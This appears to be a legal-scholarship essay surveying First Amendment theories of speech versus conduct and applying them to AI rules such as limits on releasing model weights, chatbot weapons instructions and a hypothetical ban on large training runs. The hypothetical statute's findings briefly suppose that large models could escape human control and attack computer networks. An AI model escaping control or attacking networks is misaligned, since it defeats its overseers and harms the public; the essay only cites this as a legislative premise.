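In 1975 the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely wrote about protesters whom states had prosecuted for misusing the American flag. Their cases seemed to depend on whether such a protest is speech or action. According to Wattad's *John Hart Ely* (2012), Ely thought that question had no answer because burning a flag in protest is both entirely expression and entirely conduct.

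Ely wanted courts to ask what harm the state is trying to prevent, and whether that harm would occur even if the act meant nothing to anyone. If it would, a court should weigh the state's interest against the burden on speech, as in *O'Brien*. If the harm depends on how people react to the message, the court should protect the speech unless it falls into a category defined in advance, such as threats. Defining the categories in advance keeps the facts of one unpopular case from swaying the result.

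Ely noted that state laws typically protected flags in two ways. Some provisions punished people for showing contempt for the flag. Others banned improper uses, such as attaching a symbol to it, whatever the symbol meant. Although the second kind looks neutral, Ely thought it was also about expression, because a state that keeps symbols off the flag is protecting the flag's own meaning.

For AI rules, Ely's argument makes premise 3 of the conduct argument matter much more than premise 1. Whether releasing weights is only an act or also expression doesn't decide which test applies. If a state restricts the release because it fears that the model will attack hospitals by itself, the *O'Brien* test applies either way. The best reply is that Ely was writing about plainly expressive acts. Courts can't make a state justify every rule on door locks and cooling systems under the First Amendment,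 so they still need a way to decide which acts raise the issue. Ely accepted that some conduct expresses nothing, but asking about the state's reasons doesn't show which conduct that is.

In *Speech as Conduct* (2005), Eugene Volokh argues that a law that doesn't mention speech can still restrict speech because of its content. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Eugene Debs, a socialist leader, for an antiwar speech. The provision he had broken covered any wilful obstruction of military recruitment, so the government could also have used it against someone who burned down a recruiting office. In Volokh's view, this breadth should not have helped the government, because Debs broke the provision only through what his words might persuade people to do. Volokh calls such a law "content-based as applied" and would presume it unconstitutional in that application.

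The Court has since reasoned this way about emotional distress. It held that a magazine did not have to pay damages for humiliating a famous preacher with a crude parody, although the same rule of tort law can make a man liable for humiliating a guest by lending her a swimsuit that he knows will dissolve in water.

Suppose a state makes it a crime to recklessly help someone prepare a mass killing. The state could use that law against a company that sells a fermenter to an obvious poisoner. But if it prosecuted a company because its chatbot explained how to grow a pathogen, Volokh would say the state was punishing the chatbot's answer for its content. On this view, a legislature couldn't avoid the problems of a capability trigger by passing a more general law.

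Volokh admits that his position has difficulty with laws that punish people for agreeing to fix prices or asking someone to commit a crime, because those words also do harm through their content. He wants courts to call such words speech and explain openly why the First Amendment doesn't protect them. He considers the *Giboney* doctrine indeterminate and dangerous because it lets courts skip that explanation.

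In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court looked at how the law applied to the case before it, as Volokh recommends, but it kept *Giboney*. It also treated the unprotected categories of speech as few and historic, so a state that followed Volokh's advice and argued openly for a new category covering weapons instructions from chatbots would probably lose.

### The search for bad motives

In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), Kagan, then a law professor, argued that a law's effect on the speaker can't explain First Amendment doctrine. She compared a city that bans painting swastikas on synagogues with one that bans all vandalism. Both laws forbid a vandal from painting a swastika on a synagogue, but courts would review the first far more strictly. She thought most of the doctrine made better sense as an indirect search for improper government motives.

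Judges can't read legislators' minds, and legislators can invent respectable reasons for a law, so courts treat the law's form as evidence of motive. A ban on all vandalism would be a poor way to silence one group, but legislators who ban swastikas have to think about a message, and their feelings about it may influence them.

The Supreme Court once gave more deference to a law aimed at dangerous speech than to a general law applied to speech. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), it reasoned that a legislature passing the first kind of law had considered the speech and judged it dangerous. Under *Gitlow*, a court would have deferred to a legislature that held months of hearings on what chatbots tell people, whereas today a developer would use those hearings as its best evidence that the law targets speech.

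Volokh objects that the motive theory can't explain why general laws sometimes violate the First Amendment. Legislators who ban all obstruction of recruitment may not have thought about speeches, but the government still shouldn't be able to use the ban to jail a speaker. Kagan's article suggests an answer. When someone's expression is what breaks the law, the prosecutor and jury can hardly ignore the message, so the risk of bias comes from the people who apply the law rather than the legislators who wrote it. This seems right for Debs, but it makes the theory harder to test because there is nearly always some official whose motives might be bad.

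On this theory, a broad rule is safer than a narrow one, even if it burdens more people. A security standard for every large data centre would raise little suspicion. The same standard applied only to companies that offer chatbots to the public would raise more, and an order to one company that has criticised the government would raise the most.

Kagan, now a justice, reasoned similarly in *Chiles*, suggesting that a content-based law might escape strict scrutiny if it posed no realistic danger of suppressing ideas. *Content-Neutral Restrictions Revisited*, a recent article by a Fordham law professor, also urges the Court to recognise more laws as content-based but to be more flexible about when to apply strict scrutiny. This approach would suit a state whose regulation is triggered by a model's knowledge of weapons. The state could admit that the trigger depends on content and argue about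 the danger of suppressing ideas, instead of insisting that a model's knowledge of chemistry is like a car's top speed.

### Rules that silence people by accident

Looking for bad motives does little to protect people whom a well-meant law silences. Dorf (2000), in *Incidental Burdens on Constitutional Rights*, points out that someone who loses a right may see little difference between a law that targets it and one that burdens it incidentally. Geoffrey Stone had defended some review of incidental burdens in 1987 because, as Coenen (2018) quotes him in *Free Speech and Generally Applicable Laws*, a law with only an incidental effect on expression "may have a substantial restrictive effect". Stone later explained *NAACP v. Alabama* the same way, saying that the demand for members' names had an unusually severe effect on the NAACP.

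Because nearly every law limits someone's speech in some way, Dorf (1996), in *Incidental Burdens on Fundamental Rights*, proposed heightened scrutiny only for laws that substantially burden a right. Critics cited by Coenen call that line arbitrary or unmanageable, and one fears it would protect speech too little. The Supreme Court hasn't adopted Dorf's proposal. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Court let the government confiscate an adult bookseller's stock, including thousands of copies of lawful works, as a penalty for racketeering.

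Dorf's approach would be most useful to developers challenging the rules that look least like censorship. A company could challenge a limit on electricity, or a security standard so strict that nobody could publish model weights, without first proving that electricity or weights are speech. But the company would have to show how much speech the rule prevents, which is hard if the model doesn't exist yet. Dorf also observes that speakers can usually find another way to express themselves, unlike believers whose religion requires a particular ritual.

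### What the First Amendment is for

Robert Post and Frederick Schauer think courts should look beyond the physical act to the practice it belongs to. In an essay on Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, Post (2000) argues that the First Amendment covers forms of social interaction that serve its values, such as public debate. A mathematician who publishes code for colleagues to criticise is taking part in such a practice, but someone who runs the same code to encrypt a file isn't. Post had earlier explained on similar grounds that courts treat navigational charts as products because pilots rely on them rather than argue with them.

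By that reasoning, a chatbot's answers could fall on both sides of the line. A user who argues with it about immigration is using it much as a reader uses a newspaper, while a user who copies a dosage from it is relying on it as the pilot relies on the chart. If many more people used chatbots for political argument, coverage could expand without any change in the technology. So neither Salib's claim that no human being authors a model's answers nor Bambauer's claim that data are speech would settle the matter for Post.

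Judges may undervalue a practice because it is new. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that showing films was purely a business and allowed Ohio to censor them. It did not reverse that position until 1952. Post himself was cautious about computers. Roig, a legal scholar who has studied the status of source code, quotes him as finding it "enormously difficult" to gain a reliable understanding of the relevant questions.

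Schauer mainly describes what courts leave out of the First Amendment. *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* lists antitrust law, securities regulation and much of labour law among the fields that control speech without raising any First Amendment question, so courts never apply a demanding test to their rules. A state could therefore concede that AI answers are speech in the ordinary sense and still argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover them. After *Chiles*, that argument would be hard to make without a long tradition of similar regulation.

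*The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (Schauer, 2003) also argues that people bring all sorts of legal claims under the First Amendment because of its prestige, and that which claims succeed depends more on politics and culture than on legal rules. If Schauer is right, AI developers' chances of winning First Amendment protection depend partly on whether the public sees them as more like publishers or chemical companies.

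Other scholars fear that such claims now succeed too often. Leslie Kendrick calls this "First Amendment expansionism", in which courts accept free-speech arguments that litigants once made only opportunistically. Shanor (2018), in *First Amendment Coverage*, argues that whether the First Amendment applies at all often decides a case, yet neither courts nor scholars have a coherent theory of when it applies. Two years earlier, she warned that companies could use the First Amendment to attack almost any regulation, because people do almost everything through communication.

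Her concern applies to frontier AI laws, since developers can describe training as creating information, security rules as limits on publishing, and incident reports as compelled opinions. Each description is plausible on its own, but if courts accepted all of them, a legislature could regulate little without First Amendment review.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, applies this criticism to AI. Mei expects current doctrine to protect most AI-generated pornography and political misinformation, and to invalidate many rules on how platforms moderate content. Mei blames a shift since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over it, and warns that free speech is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself". Mei agrees with Barthold about much of what the doctrine protects, but thinks the doctrine should be rebuilt for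 that reason.

The usual reply is that the law must stay neutral between speakers to guard against abuse. The American Constitution Society's *The First Amendment Adrift?* attributes this reply to defenders of the newer doctrine. Huey Long's tax on Louisiana's big newspapers gives it some force, because the tax was an economic regulation and a court that ignored such regulations would have let it stand. But that example justifies examining taxes that single out newspapers, not every rule that costs a publisher money.

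### A ban on training large language models

Suppose a state bans training a language model with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature says in its findings that such models could escape human control, attack computer networks and teach people to make weapons. The ban has no exceptions, and no official can grant a permit.

Ely would probably apply the *O'Brien* test to the findings on escape and network attacks, but not to the finding on weapons. Volokh's test for general laws is slightly more favorable to the state, because a developer breaks the ban by running processors, before anyone has received information from the model. He would presumably still object if the state relied mainly on the weapons finding.

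Under Kagan's theory, the words "language model" in the ban are a warning sign, because the legislators who wrote them must have been thinking about machines that produce text. The ban also applies to very few companies. Both facts justify some review. But the ban doesn't require permits, which helps the state's case because no official can approve a friendly company's training run and refuse a critic's.

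Stone and Dorf would see the same feature as a disadvantage. If officials usually grant licences, a licensing requirement delays some models, while the ban stops all of them for as long as it lasts. A legislature therefore has to weigh limiting officials' discretion, which reduces suspicion about its motives, against letting them make exceptions, which reduces the burden. It can partly achieve both aims by requiring officials to approve every application that meets a published security standard.

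Post's answer depends less on the training than on whether large language models have become a medium through which people exchange ideas, as cinema did. If they have, a ban on making them is like a ban on film projectors, and courts should review it. Shanor and Kendrick would be more wary of that analogy, because a lawyer can draw a similar one for most industrial equipment. If a court shared their concern, it might treat the ban as an ordinary safety rule and apply rational-basis review.

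Coenen, who tries to organise the Supreme Court's cases rather than replace them, sorts general laws into three groups:

- a law that applies because of what someone communicates gets strict scrutiny, as Coenen reads *Holder*;
- a law that applies to an expressive act for other reasons gets intermediate scrutiny, as in *O'Brien*;
- a law that applies to an act that expresses nothing, and reduces speech only as a further consequence, gets no First Amendment scrutiny, as in *Arcara*.

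The training ban seems to belong in the third group, but Coenen finds many exceptions in that group. In one, *United States v. Albertini* (1985), a man whom the military had barred from a base went back for a protest against nuclear weapons. Walking through a gate expresses nothing, yet the Court applied *O'Brien*. Coenen suggests that the entry may have been too closely related to the protest to be treated separately. Campbell (2016), in *Speech-Facilitating Conduct*, finds the same problem in rules on recording and campaign contributions, where the state restricts an early step towards speech. A developer would say that training is as closely related to a chatbot's answers as entering the base was to the protest. The state would answer that the protest followed within hours, while a trained model may need months of further work and might never reach the public.

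These theories use the word "conduct" differently. Ely and Volokh let a state regulate an act as conduct only after concluding that the harm doesn't depend on a message. Kagan treats the word mostly as a sign that the legislature's motives were probably innocent, and Dorf considers it less important than the size of the burden. Post would call a practice conduct only after deciding that protecting it isn't a purpose of the First Amendment.

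The conduct label largely decides the outcome in Coenen's third group, where a court asks whether the act that broke the law was expressive and, if it wasn't, normally stops without examining the state's reasons. Defenders of AI rules need courts to take this approach if they want rational-basis review. It works well for a rule on door locks because nobody has to decide where locking ends and speaking begins. For the training ban, a judge must first decide whether to consider the training run alone or as the first stage of answering users, and calling it conduct doesn't help with that choice.
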